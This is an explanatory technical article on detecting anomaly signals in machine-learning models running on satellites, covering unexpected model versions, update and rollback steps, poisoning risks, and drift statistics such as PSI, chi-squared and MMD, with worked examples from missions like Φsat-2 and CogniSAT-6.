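# Anomaly signals in machine-learning systems on board spacecraft

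## How a machine-learning model runs on a spacecraft and what can disturb it

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Satellite operators now run trained models on spacecraft computers, often to sort images before they take up time on the radio link. Such a program is called an onboard model, and each run on one input is called an inference. Operators cannot physically inspect a computer in orbit, so they rely on telemetry (the measurements and status reports that the spacecraft sends to the ground) and on the model outputs they receive. An anomaly signal is an unexpected observation in this data that suggests a problem without proving one. Examples include a model version that nobody ordered, a cloud filter that rejects twice as many images as it did last month, and an inference that takes longer than usual.

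### From the sensor to the action

The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1 is the simplest example. Clouds spoil many pictures of the Earth's surface, and sending those pictures to the ground wastes scarce transmission capacity. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) dates the launch to 3 September 2020 and calls Φ-sat-1 the first European satellite to use AI operationally to sort Earth-observation data.

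Φ-Sat-1 filtered its images with a neural network named CloudScout. A camera, HyperScout-2, recorded the scene in many narrow bands of colour, and preprocessing software selected some of these bands and converted them into the form the network expected. The network ran on the Myriad 2, a low-power Intel chip for machine learning that the project had tested for resistance to radiation (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021, *The Φ-Sat-1 mission*). It classified each image as cloudy or not cloudy, and on that basis the satellite was to transmit images with less than 70% cloud and discard the rest. In *CloudScout*, Giuffrida, Diana and de Gioia measured 92% accuracy and 1% false positives, meaning clear scenes classified as cloudy. They tested the network on images from another satellite, Sentinel-2, which they had processed to imitate HyperScout-2.

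If a filter of this kind discards a clear image, operators on the ground never receive the picture that would reveal the mistake. According to SatNews (2020), Φ-sat-1 avoided this problem for the first weeks by saving every image and recording the network's decision for each, so that people could compare the two.

Φsat-2, launched in 2024, runs a longer chain of processing steps, and its early results show how a model can go wrong while all the equipment works. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that looks for algal blooms, sediment plumes and oil spills. ("Anomaly" in the title means unusual water, not a problem with the satellite.) Software cuts each image into tiles of 32 × 32 pixels, and a small model keeps the tiles that contain enough sea. A neural network with about one million parameters condenses each of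 these tiles into 16 numbers. A statistical model of normal sea then scores each tile between 0 and 1, based on how far its 16 numbers lie from those of normal sea. Tiles with high scores go to a last model, which labels their pixels as sea, oil, algae or sediment.

The team first checked that the software ran properly by processing the same image in the mission environment and on the ground servers. The tile scores differed by 0.0006 on average and the pixel labels disagreed in 0.04% of cases, probably because of rounding. When the team then tried the application on two real images, it marked large areas of ordinary sea as unusual, mostly as sediment. The simulated training images had expressed brightness as the fraction of sunlight that the scene reflects (reflectance), while the real ones contained values from 0 to 4,095 on a different physical scale. Dividing those values by 4,095 put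 them in the right range but did not convert them to reflectance. The simulation also started from Sentinel-2 images, whose pixels cover 10 to 60 metres on the ground, compared with 4.75 metres for Φsat-2. Szywala and colleagues retrained the models on 16 real images and obtained F1-scores (a combined measure of missed and false detections) above 94% on eight others. They warn that the sample is small, and they had not yet uploaded the new version when they published their account in October 2026.

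On CogniSAT-6, the final step in processing an image is to turn the spacecraft. The British company Open Cosmos built and operates the satellite, and the Dublin firm Ubotica developed its machine-learning processor (The Next Web, *A satellite just used AI to make its own decisions in space*, 2025). In July 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used the satellite to test Dynamic Targeting, a technique in which onboard software analyses a view of the ground ahead and selects what to photograph. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025), written before the flight, describes the planned sequence. The satellite takes a picture 40 to 50 degrees ahead and transfers it from the camera to the processor. Software preprocesses the picture, analyses it and converts the result into pointing commands. The satellite then turns and photographs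 its target from nearly overhead. Because of the satellite's orbital speed, all of this must happen within 60 to 90 seconds. In the test the process took under 90 seconds with no human input, so anyone on the ground who doubted the model's output would have been too late to intervene. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) described the technique as still being tested.

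### A file of numbers and its settings

A neural network stores what it has learned in a file of numbers called weights. Its basic step is a weighted sum passed through a function, y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The network multiplies each incoming value x by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the total. It repeats this an enormous number of times for each image. No single weight stands for "cloud", so a person can learn almost nothing about how the model will behave by reading the file. The weights come with settings that specify which colour bands to use and in what order, what to divide the brightness by, and the score above which a tile counts as unusual. The scaling problem on Φsat-2 probably did part of its damage through these settings, with every weight intact.

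When the application starts, the computer typically copies the model file from storage into working memory and uses that copy for inference. To replace the model, operators send up a new file during a contact window, when the spacecraft can exchange data with a ground station. *CloudScout*'s design requirements limited the network to 5 megabytes so that the uplink could carry new versions during the mission. The designers expected to reconfigure the satellite by changing only the weights.

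Inspecting the model's results depends on the same link in the other direction, where there is more data to send. An image of 4,096 × 4,096 pixels in eight bands contains about 134 million values, or some 200 megabytes at 12 bits each before compression, while the model's result for that image fits into a few bytes. If the satellite sent down the full input of every inference for people to check, the model would no longer reduce the amount of data transmitted, which was the reason for running it on board.

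Power, heat and memory tighten the limit further. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in telemetry from the satellite BUPT-1 that temperature and energy supply limited the usable computing capacity. A satellite gets its power from sunlight and batteries, and it can get rid of heat only by radiating it away. A self-test, or a second model that checks the first, uses computing capacity and memory that the mission also needs. Operators therefore choose in advance a few things to record, and most later arguments about a strange result have to rely on those records.

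### Four groups of causes

Odd behaviour in an onboard model can come from a planned change, a change in the spacecraft's surroundings, an accidental fault or deliberate interference. Most signals could have more than one of these causes.

A planned change is one the operators made deliberately, such as uploading a retrained model or moving a threshold. It produces a real signal, which is puzzling only to people who did not know about the change. In *On-Orbit Space AI*, Wang (2026) argues that missions should treat model updates as governed, auditable artefacts, introduce them in stages and be able to roll them back. Operators who keep such records can check whether a planned change explains a signal.

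When the surroundings change, the input differs but the model and the computer stay the same. The cause can be a new season or region, or a camera that slowly loses sensitivity. Data drift is the usual term for a change over time in the data a model receives, and it does not imply an attack. The false alarms on Φsat-2 also belong in this group, although there the input changed all at once, in the move from simulator to orbit.

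In an accidental fault, hardware or software stops working as its builders intended. Wang lists three consequences of radiation: crashes, bit flips (a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, in space often because of a charged particle) and silent data corruption. Silent corruption is the hardest for an observer to detect, because the satellite still reports normal operation while its results are wrong.

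Deliberate interference covers four kinds of attack on a model:

- Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It happens before launch or before an update, usually on the ground.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. On all other inputs the model can pass its tests.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make the model answer wrongly. The model file stays untouched.
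- File tampering changes the weights or settings directly, in storage, in memory or on the way to the spacecraft.

*Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity*, by Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, collects more than 200 publicly reported security incidents involving satellites between 1962 and 2026, including jamming, false navigation signals and break-ins at ground stations. It classes attacks on machine learning, the fourth group here, as emerging and prospective, separate from the historically confirmed categories. An operator whose cloud filter behaves strangely therefore has little precedent for suspecting an attack on the model. However, public reports would miss an attack that nobody noticed, and a well-made backdoor is designed to go unnoticed.

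### Indicators of compromise and indicators of behaviour

Computer security uses two kinds of indicator to describe a suspicious trace. An indicator of compromise is a fixed trace of a known attack, such as the hash of a known malicious file. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes.) Because the test looks for an exact match, it fails against anything new, and spacecraft software is often so specific to its mission that an attacker's file would be new as well. An indicator of behaviour is a pattern of activity that is suspicious in its context, such as a valid command at an unplanned time.

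SPARTA, a public catalogue of attack techniques against spacecraft, relies on the second kind. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded American research centre, launched the catalogue in October 2022 and added the indicators in April 2025. One indicator, UACE-1, fires when the spacecraft executes a hardware command outside its authorised time window. Such commands should be rare and planned, so an unplanned one stands out. Another, UACE-2, fires when a hardware command leaves a component in a configuration that differs from the baseline, the recorded normal state against which operators judge a signal. Both rules compare an observed value with an expected one, but SPARTA leaves the expected value as a placeholder, so each mission must fill in its own schedule and configuration.

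In *Hacking Space to Defend It*, Tinney and Bailey (2025) tested this on a NASA spacecraft simulator, using a detection program that covered about 30 of the indicators. For the indicator on unexpected time jumps, the program compares the spacecraft's clock with the expected time and reports any difference of more than five seconds. Operators on the ground can change this limit by command. Tinney and Bailey call indicators of compromise deterministic and indicators of behaviour probabilistic, and they caution that one triggered indicator does not mean that the corresponding attack is under way. For example, UACE-2 would also fire after an authorised change that someone forgot to enter in the baseline.

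The list has 193 entries in ten groups. None concerns a machine-learning model's version, the mix of its outputs, its confidence (the score a model attaches to its own answer) or how long an inference takes. Several entries are related, because a model is also a file in memory that runs on a processor and takes input from sensors.

| SPARTA entry | What it watches | Possible use for an onboard model |
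|---|---|---|
| SIUU-5 | Software updates outside the schedule | A model upload that nobody planned |
| SIUU-24 | A return to an older firmware version | An outdated model in place of the current one |
| DISE-1, DISE-2 | Data files and update files with an unexpected hash | An altered model file |
| SMSR-7 | Changes to the star map in a star tracker, by hash | A pattern to copy: a reference file on which an instrument's answers depend |
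| MIRE-18 | Bit flips in critical memory regions | Damaged weights, if the mission lists their region as critical |
| SMSR-11 | High processor use by an unauthorised process | A competitor that slows inference down |
| DISE-12 | Disagreement between redundant sensors | Bad input to the model |

Machine learning comes up twice. In DISE-7, it is a suggested tool for detecting odd sensor and actuator behaviour. DISE-17, which covers unauthorised changes to critical onboard values, lists "Poisoned AI/ML Training Data" with the system clock and the command counters. Monitoring training data makes sense on a satellite that trains its model in orbit. But a satellite running a model like CloudScout, which was trained on the ground on Sentinel-2 images, may have no training data on board to monitor. If a poisoned model arrived in a scheduled update with the expected hash, it could pass the file, update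 and memory checks in the table and be detectable only from its outputs.

### Signals in context

A model's answers are harder to judge than hardware commands. A schedule states exactly when a command may run, but no document states how many images a cloud filter should reject, because the number depends on the season and where the satellite pointed. For Φsat-2, Szywala and colleagues chose river mouths for their training images because sediment collects there. A high share of sediment labels is therefore normal over an estuary but would be strange in mid-ocean. The right response to an image also depends on the operating mode. Chien and colleagues planned one mode for CogniSAT-6 that avoids clouds and another that seeks them, so the same cloudy image should turn the spacecraft away from the clouds in the first mode and towards them in the second.

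A baseline for a learned model therefore has to be conditional. In its simplest form, operators express an observed value x as a distance from what is usual in context c:

z = (x − μ_c) / σ_c

Here μ_c is the mean of past values in that context and σ_c is their standard deviation. Suppose a filter rejects 70% of a day's images. Over a rainy region where it rejects 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, z is 1, which is no cause for concern. Over a desert where it rejects 10% on average, with the same standard deviation, z is 6.

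Leaving out the context can also hide a fault. If the satellite photographs both regions equally often, its overall average is 35%. A broken filter that rejects 35% of images everywhere would match that average while letting through cloudy images of the rainy region and discarding good images of the desert. Using finer contexts reveals this, but each division by region, season and mode leaves fewer past images for estimating μ_c and σ_c, and a new mission may have very few to divide. The Φsat-2 team, for example, had labelled 24 real images for retraining and testing.

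## Unexplained changes of model version

Operators can detect an unexplained change of model version without a statistical baseline, because they can record in advance which version each satellite should be running. Any other version is an anomaly signal. Interpreting the signal is harder, because a satellite holds several descriptions of its model and they do not always match.

### What "version" refers to

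For an onboard model, the word can mean any of five things:

- The label is a name or number that people choose, such as "clouds-v7".
- The file hash identifies the exact bytes of the stored model. With the common SHA-256 method it takes up 32 bytes, however large the model is.
- The preprocessing settings determine the form in which the model receives each image.
- The compiled form is a translation of the model for a particular accelerator, a chip that speeds up machine learning.
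- The working copy is the set of weights that the computer has loaded into memory and uses for inference.

The label is the weakest evidence, because nothing forces it to match the weights or settings. *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations* (Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues, 2025) describes how models are loaded on Mission Persistence, a small satellite on which the Canadian company Mission Control planned to run and regularly update its models. A configuration file names a metadata file, which the payload software uses to load a model. Operators can replace the metadata and the model separately, so they could overwrite the weights without updating the label, or change the label without changing the model. A change in the settings is even harder to notice, because the label and the hash of the weights both stay the same.

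Compilation causes a different kind of mismatch. In *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery*, Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues (2023) converted their flood-mapping models for Intel's Myriad X chip. The conversion shortened each weight to 16 bits and roughly halved the files, in one case from 30 to 15 megabytes. The converted file represents the same model as the training file but has a different hash, so an operator who compares the two hashes will see a mismatch even when nothing is wrong. A newer release of the conversion software can also produce different bytes from the same weights.

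The working copy can differ from all of these. If operators replace the stored file while the application is running, the file has the new hash, but the application keeps using the old weights until it restarts.

Operators can combine several hashes into one value, V = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ h₃), where H is the hash function and ‖ means placing the hashes end to end. Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the hashes of the weights, the settings and the compiled file. V changes if any of the three files changes, and it fits into 32 bytes of telemetry. V does not cover the working copy, which software has to measure in memory.

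A reference image tests the whole processing chain at once. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues stored a Sentinel-2 image on the satellite before launch and processed it both in orbit and on a similar computer on the ground. The two water maps agreed on more than 99.99% of the image. If a later run on the same image gave a clearly different map, something in the chain would have changed, even if the model's version label had not.

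### Why operators replace a model

*AI in Space for Scientific Missions* (2024) gives two ordinary reasons for retraining a model during a mission: the instruments have collected new observations, or operators have recalibrated them. The flood-mapping team had a more pressing reason, because its model, WorldFloods, produced mostly random noise on images from the satellite's own camera. WorldFloods went into orbit in June 2021 on a satellite carrier built by D-Orbit. It had been trained on Sentinel-2 images, which have calibrated colours and 10-metre pixels, but the carrier's webcam-like camera had uncalibrated colours and pixels of about a kilometre.

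Mateo-Garcia and colleagues first tried matching the colours of the two cameras, and then retraining on Sentinel-2 images reduced to the coarser resolution, but neither gave satisfactory results. They then downloaded four pictures from the onboard camera, marked land, water and cloud by hand, and retrained the networks on 5,048 overlapping tiles from these pictures. To measure the effect, they trained on three pictures, tested on the fourth, and repeated this for each picture. They scored the networks by intersection over union, which is the area that both the model and the hand-drawn map mark as water, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. The original networks scored very low, but the retrained ones scored about as well as the originals had on Sentinel-2 images, or better.

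The test used only four pictures, and the new model still marked water where there was none in a corner that the lens had darkened. But the team did complete the update. They chose a small network because the mission limited uploaded packets to 500 kilobytes, then sent its compressed weights to the satellite, which used them to make a water map and sent it back. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that a machine-learning payload can be updated after deployment.

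Bonham-Carter and colleagues want to make such replacements routine. They expect covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the correct label for any given image stays the same:

P_train(X) ≠ P_orbit(X), while P_train(Y | X) = P_orbit(Y | X)

Here X is an image and Y its correct label. Their ground system collects new images from the satellite, labels them, then retrains and tests the model. To pass, a model must reach 70% accuracy and process test images on a replica of the flight hardware. The team also checks how well it performs on images from another satellite with the same type of camera. Approved models go into a registry with their metadata files.

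The pre-launch model sorted images into 11 classes, such as water, cloud and urban land, with 86.9% accuracy on Sentinel-2 test data. To imitate a year in orbit, Bonham-Carter and colleagues divided the data into four seasonal blocks and retrained the model after each. The model performed better as it was trained on more blocks. They caution that the blocks did not form a true time series, and that by the third block the model had already been trained on 75% of the training data, which probably helped it with the last. Writing before the launch, which they expected in June 2025, they planned to compare updated models in orbit with unchanged ones.

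### The steps of an update

An unexpected version can arise at any step between training and rollback (a return to an earlier version). SPARTA describes several of the attacks in this table, including the theft of signing keys and changes to an update's version data.

| Step | Harmless failure | Hostile act |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the ground | An engineer saves new weights under an old name | Someone alters the training data or the model |
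| Validation | The team tests one build and delivers another | Someone replaces the file after the tests |
| Signing | An operator signs the wrong build | Someone signs a malicious build with a stolen key |
| Uplink | A contact ends before the last piece arrives | Someone alters a patch on a ground server |
| Verification | The expected hash belongs to the file before compilation | Someone changes the expected hash along with the file |
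| Activation | The application does not restart and keeps the old weights | A hidden change waits for a particular operating mode |
| Monitoring | Telemetry contains the label from outdated metadata | Someone falsifies the reported version |
| Rollback | A crash brings back the previous version | Someone forces a return to a version with a known weakness |

The operators' computer signs an update by calculating the update's hash and processing that hash with a secret key. The satellite checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly these bytes.

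Uploading a model can take more than a day. *SateLight* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures of four to six contacts a day, each lasting about 10 minutes, at tens to a few hundred kilobits per second. At 200 kilobits per second, a full contact carries 15 megabytes, and a model at CloudScout's limit of 5 megabytes would need 200 seconds. ResNet50, a widely used image network, takes up 94 megabytes according to *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023), so it would need seven contacts, spread over more than a day.

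Engineers therefore prefer to send only the differences. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* proposes changing a small number of weights and transmitting only those. In *Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data* (2026), the satellite receives a compact set of parameters and merges it into the original model. Mission Persistence uses patch files, which its operators schedule a separate session to apply, so the satellite can hold a complete update for a while and still run the old model.

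SateLight, built by Wen and colleagues, compares the old and new software on the ground and sends only the differences to the satellite, which rebuilds the new version. For an object-detection program with about 10% of its code changed, the differences took two seconds to transmit, while the complete package would have taken almost 11 hours. In trials with ten programs on a Raspberry Pi, a small commercial computer, every rebuilt program matched the version tested on the ground. *AI Infrastructure in Space*, by Li and colleagues, reports this success rate as a result from the satellite BUPT-2, but Wen and colleagues ran only one test there, with an encryption program, and judged it by a telemetry count of successful commands and by the operators' confirmation. Their trials also changed program code, whereas retraining can alter nearly every weight in a model, so that sending only the differences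 would barely reduce the amount of data sent.

When a satellite assembles a new model on board, the expected hash depends on the old version. Operators calculate this hash by applying the same patch to their own copy of the old file. If the satellite's old file differs from that copy, the patch produces an untested model. Merging parameters can also cause a harmless mismatch, because the ground computer and the satellite may round the sums differently. The resulting files then have different hashes but produce almost the same outputs.

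Rollback can happen without action from the ground. SateLight keeps the previous version and restores it when a program ends with an error code. This took 36 seconds in a ground test, so on a satellite it could start and finish between two contacts. The error code reveals crashes but not wrong answers, so a retrained cloud filter that classified every desert as cloud would finish normally and stay in place.

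### Ordinary causes of an unexpected version

A missing log entry is the simplest explanation. One person may upload a patch and another schedule its application for days later, with neither recording the change of version. SPARTA's security requirements include updating the spacecraft's component inventory with every update, which would prevent this. If the entry is missing, operators can search the registry for the reported hash and the command history for the session that applied the patch. Finding both supports the harmless explanation, although an intruder in the ground system could have used the same procedure.

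During a staggered rollout, satellites run different versions on purpose. Operators of a constellation may update two satellites, watch them for a week and then update the rest. A satellite that misses a contact also falls behind its group. Operators should therefore compare each satellite's version with the one planned for it at that stage, because comparing it with its neighbours' versions would produce a false alarm at every stage.

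An incomplete uplink leaves different traces depending on how the satellite's software stores the pieces of the file. If it collects them in a separate area and checks them before activation, the old version keeps running after the planned update date. If it writes each piece over the old file, an interruption leaves a mixture whose hash matches neither version. A list of the received pieces distinguishes an interrupted transfer from a file that someone replaced entirely.

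After a reset, the computer may load an older copy of the model from protected storage, perhaps the one from before launch. The version changes at the moment of the reset, and the hash matches a known earlier release. Operators still have to find out why the computer reset, since an attacker could have caused the reset.

A contractor can also make an authorised change that the satellite's operators learn about only from telemetry. This can happen with a hosted payload, which is equipment that one organisation operates on another's spacecraft, often with its own commands and file transfers. The flood-mapping project combined a D-Orbit spacecraft, a computer from the Swedish company Unibap and software from Trillium Technologies, so the organisation that flew the satellite had not written the model. According to SPARTA, an attacker who exploits the gap between the two organisations can look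 like a contractor sending routine commands. The operators should ask the contractor for the hash of the approved release, through a channel that does not depend on the payload's own ground system.

Weights may also change without an upload. *Rapid Distributed Fine-tuning of a Segmentation Model Onboard Satellites* (2024) examines satellites that retrain a model on their own images and exchange the resulting weights. It uses a benchmark on a satellite processor and a model of the satellites' power and temperature. Operators of such satellites have no expected hash to compare with the new weights, so they would need a signed record of each training round instead.

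### Comparing the label, the hash and the log

Suppose that a satellite should be running clouds-v7, whose hash begins with 3f9a. The operators activated it on 2 March, and the log contains no later update. The registry also holds clouds-v6, whose hash begins with b210. On 10 March, telemetry might contain any of these combinations:

| Label | Hash of the stored file | Log since 2 March | Conclusion |
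|---|---|---|---|
| clouds-v8 | 3f9a (v7) | No entries | The weights are unchanged and the label is wrong |
| clouds-v6 | b210 (v6) | A computer reset on 9 March | The satellite has returned to the previous model |
| clouds-v7 | e47c (unknown) | No entries | The file has changed under its old label |

If the model is labeled clouds-v8, operators should look for an edit to the metadata and then check the hash of the settings, because the same edit may have changed them too. If the settings match, operators can correct the label and leave the model running.

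The reset is a plausible explanation for the change to clouds-v6. The operators can check whether the version changed at the time of the reset and whether an intact copy of clouds-v7 remains in storage. If the version changed an hour before the reset, the reset did not cause it.

The unknown hash is the most serious result, but an operator who reads only the label would miss it. A broken patch, an unrecorded change by a contractor, a bit flip or tampering could produce it. Downloading the whole file might be too slow, but the satellite can divide it into blocks and send down a hash for each. A 5-megabyte model in 4-kilobyte blocks gives 1,250 hashes, or 40 kilobytes. If nearly every block differs, the satellite probably holds another build. A single differing block suggests local damage such as a bit flip, although someone could also have edited a few weights on purpose. Operators should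 save the evidence before they reload clouds-v7, since reloading destroys the altered file.

### Protected updates on reconfigurable chips

Some satellites run their models on a system-on-chip FPGA, which combines an ordinary processor with circuits that engineers can rewire by loading a file called a bitstream. A new model can require a new circuit, so the model's version includes the bitstream. Li, Novruzov and colleagues (2026) propose protections for these chips in *AegisSat*. They assume an attacker who fully knows the satellite's hardware, software and procedures and is a legitimate customer allowed to upload bitstreams or models to a shared payload. Such an attacker might try to read other customers' data, disrupt the mission or manipulate a model's answers.

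When the chip starts, code that nobody can alter checks the signature of the first program, which checks the next one, and so on up to the circuits and models. During operation, hardware barriers keep each customer's programs and circuits out of other customers' memory. Every update carries a signature, a sequence number and a timestamp, so that an attacker cannot resend an old command. If an update fails these checks, the satellite discards it and records an alert. The satellite also compares version numbers and rejects older bitstreams.

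If an update fails, the satellite returns to a golden image, a tested configuration stored in read-only memory. The golden image is an old version, so the ban on older versions must exempt it. An unexpected return to the golden image can mean that recovery worked as intended, or that someone deliberately caused the failure that triggered the recovery.

Li, Novruzov and colleagues tested part of this design on a development board. Loading a circuit took an average of 495 milliseconds for a tiny image-classification network and 528 milliseconds for a simple bit-shifting circuit, over 25 trials each. The network processed inputs of only 6 × 6 values, and a program on the same board stood in for the ground station. They did not time the same operation without the protections, so their results don't show how much of the half second the security checks take. They consider the delay acceptable but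 leave the power consumption of the hardware barriers on small satellites as an open problem.

### A poisoned model with a valid signature

All these checks compare a file with the one that the operators approved. Kaczmarek (2025), in *AI cybersecurity*, points out that data poisoning compromises a model from the start. The operators then sign the poisoned model, so its signature and hash are both valid. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024) likens changing a pre-trained model to tampering with a program's source code, but reviewers cannot read weights the way they read code.

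Li, Novruzov and colleagues propose guarding against poisoning by signing each update and testing it against expected behaviour. Only the behavioural test can detect a model that was bad before it was signed, and the faults it can detect depend on what it measures. The pre-launch model for Mission Persistence reached 86.9% accuracy, and the pass mark was 70%. If its 11 classes were equally common and it recognised them equally well, it could stop recognising one class entirely and still score 79%. A minimum accuracy for each class would catch that failure, but a model with a backdoor would still pass unless the test images happened to contain the trigger.

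The source of the test images also matters. Bonham-Carter and colleagues divide each labelled dataset into training, validation and test images. If someone tampers with the labels before this division, the test set will contain the same errors, and a model that repeats them will score better. Their process lets a model generate labels but requires a person to review them, and the reviewer could notice the tampering. Test images from an independent source would be a stronger check.

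The system also keeps training logs and lists of the images in each dataset. If investigators later discover tampering in a dataset, they can use these records to identify every version trained on it and the satellites that received one. They then need a replacement from before the tampering, and the previous version may not qualify if it was trained on the same images.

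## Shifts in outputs and unexpected classifications

When checks on the model file find nothing, operators can still examine the model's outputs for two kinds of anomaly signal. One is a single surprising classification, such as "cloudy" for an image of a cloudless desert. The other is a change in the overall mix of outputs, as when a filter that usually labels 40% of images as cloudy starts labelling 50% that way. Either can occur without the other, because a few strange classifications barely change the mix, and the mix can change while every classification looks reasonable.

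### A single surprising answer

A model with no fault still misclassifies some images. Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, trained a copy of the CloudScout network and measured a false-positive rate of 2.46%. If a satellite with this filter takes 1,000 images a day and 600 of them are clear, it will discard about 15 clear images a day.

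If operators still have the image that produced an unexpected classification, they can run it through the same model version on the ground. If the result is the same, the cause is in the image or in what the model has learned. If the result is normal, something probably went wrong in the satellite's processing. A few errors scattered around the world are routine, but an error that recurs whenever the satellite passes over one place needs an explanation.

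Software can also check whether an image is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on images of the same classes from another. Accuracy fell from about 98% on the first collection to between 84% and 91% on the second. They also used one of the networks to test six methods of telling individual unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The methods scored 0.71 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When set to detect 95% of unfamiliar images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of familiar ones, so on a satellite they would raise an alarm for most ordinary images.

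Tests on groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the change better than tests on single images, and the best worked consistently even with 16. But a satellite has to wait to collect each group, and Almansour and Tonguz didn't include that delay in their timings. A group test can also miss a few very strange images among many normal ones. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the dataset-testing software DataEval, therefore recommends using both kinds of test.

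### Three kinds of shift

When the mix of outputs changes, the data may have changed in one of three ways. As before, X is an image and Y its correct label.

- **Covariate shift**, the kind that the Mission Persistence team expects, changes the images but not their correct labels. An ageing detector, for example, produces darker pictures of the same forests and clouds.
- **Prior shift** changes how common each class is, while the images within each class look the same as before: P_train(Y) ≠ P_orbit(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. A cloudier season has this effect.
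- **Concept drift** changes the correct label for images that look the same: P_train(Y | X) ≠ P_orbit(Y | X). Suppose that dark rectangles in a coastal region used to be fish ponds, but after a change in land use most of them are solar farms. A model that labels them "water" gives the same answers as before, and most of those answers are now wrong.

Many changes in land use are only prior shifts. If farmers clear a forest to plant crops, the new fields look like existing ones, so the model can still recognise them. Different kinds of shift also occur together. For example, winter brings both more cloud and weaker sunlight.

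After a covariate shift, operators can recalibrate the camera or retrain the model on recent images. A prior shift may need only a new baseline or a different threshold. Concept drift requires new labels, because a model trained on the old ones would give wrong answers.

### Three statistics for the mix

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit-scoring model. Satellite operators can apply it to a model's output classes:

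PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of class i in the baseline and aᵢ its share in recent outputs. The index is zero if the shares are identical. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 indicate a small change and values above 0.25 a large one. The index measures the size of a change but does not account for the number of images, so it cannot be used alone to judge whether the change could be due to chance.

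A chi-squared test answers that question:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Oᵢ is the number of recent images in class i, and Eᵢ is the number expected from the baseline. With three classes and an unchanged class mix, χ² exceeds 5.99 by chance in 5% of cases, but only if the images are independent.

The class shares can stay the same while the images themselves change. To detect this, operators can compare features, the numbers into which a network condenses an image. One suitable distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

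MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here x and x′ are the features of two baseline images, and y and y′ are those of two recent ones. The function k is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly k falls as the images become less similar. If both groups come from the same distribution, images resemble those in the other group as much as those in their own, and the distance is near zero. To test whether a larger distance could be due to chance, software pools the two groups, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the distance for each split.

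| Statistic | Data needed without correct labels | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | Baseline and recent shares of each predicted class | Ignores the number of images |
| Chi-squared | Baseline shares, recent counts and an estimate of how many images are independent | Gives false alarms if similar images count separately |
| MMD | Features of baseline images and recent images | Also reacts to changes that do not affect the answers |

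A few class counts fit easily into telemetry. Features take more room, but not much. On Φsat-2, where each tile has 16 features, a baseline of 1,000 tiles would take up 64 kilobytes at four bytes per number.

None of the three statistics measures accuracy. In the solar-farm example, neither the images nor the model's answers change, so all three would stay near zero while the model became less accurate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual test for concept drift, which compares prediction errors over time and therefore needs correct labels. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring how much each input contributes to a model's answers, but acknowledges that this cannot detect concept drift either.

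### A filter that finds more cloud

Suppose a filter's baseline is 35% clear, 25% partly cloudy and 40% cloudy. Over the latest period the shares are 25%, 25% and 50%.

| Class | Baseline | Recent | Contribution to PSI | Contribution to χ², 1,000 images | Contribution to χ², 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.034 | 28.6 | 1.1 |
| Partly cloudy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
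| Cloudy | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.022 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 0.056 | 53.6 | 2.1 |

The stability index is 0.056, a small change by the rule of thumb. With 1,000 independent images, however, χ² is 53.6, which would almost never occur by chance. The two results are compatible because, for small changes, χ² is roughly the index multiplied by the number of images, so even a small change can be statistically significant in a large sample.

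Satellite images are seldom independent. If the satellite took the 1,000 images in 40 passes of 25, and each pass crossed a single weather system, the images within a pass might be almost identical. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent images as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of images, m the number per pass and ρ the correlation between images from the same pass. With ρ = 1, the 1,000 images are worth only 40, and χ² falls to 2.1. An unchanged filter would produce a value at least that high about a third of the time. Even with ρ = 0.5, the images are worth 77 and χ² is 4.1, still below 5.99. Operators who ignore the correlation would investigate ordinary weather as a fault. The same problem affects the random splits for MMD, so software should keep the images from one pass together when it splits them.

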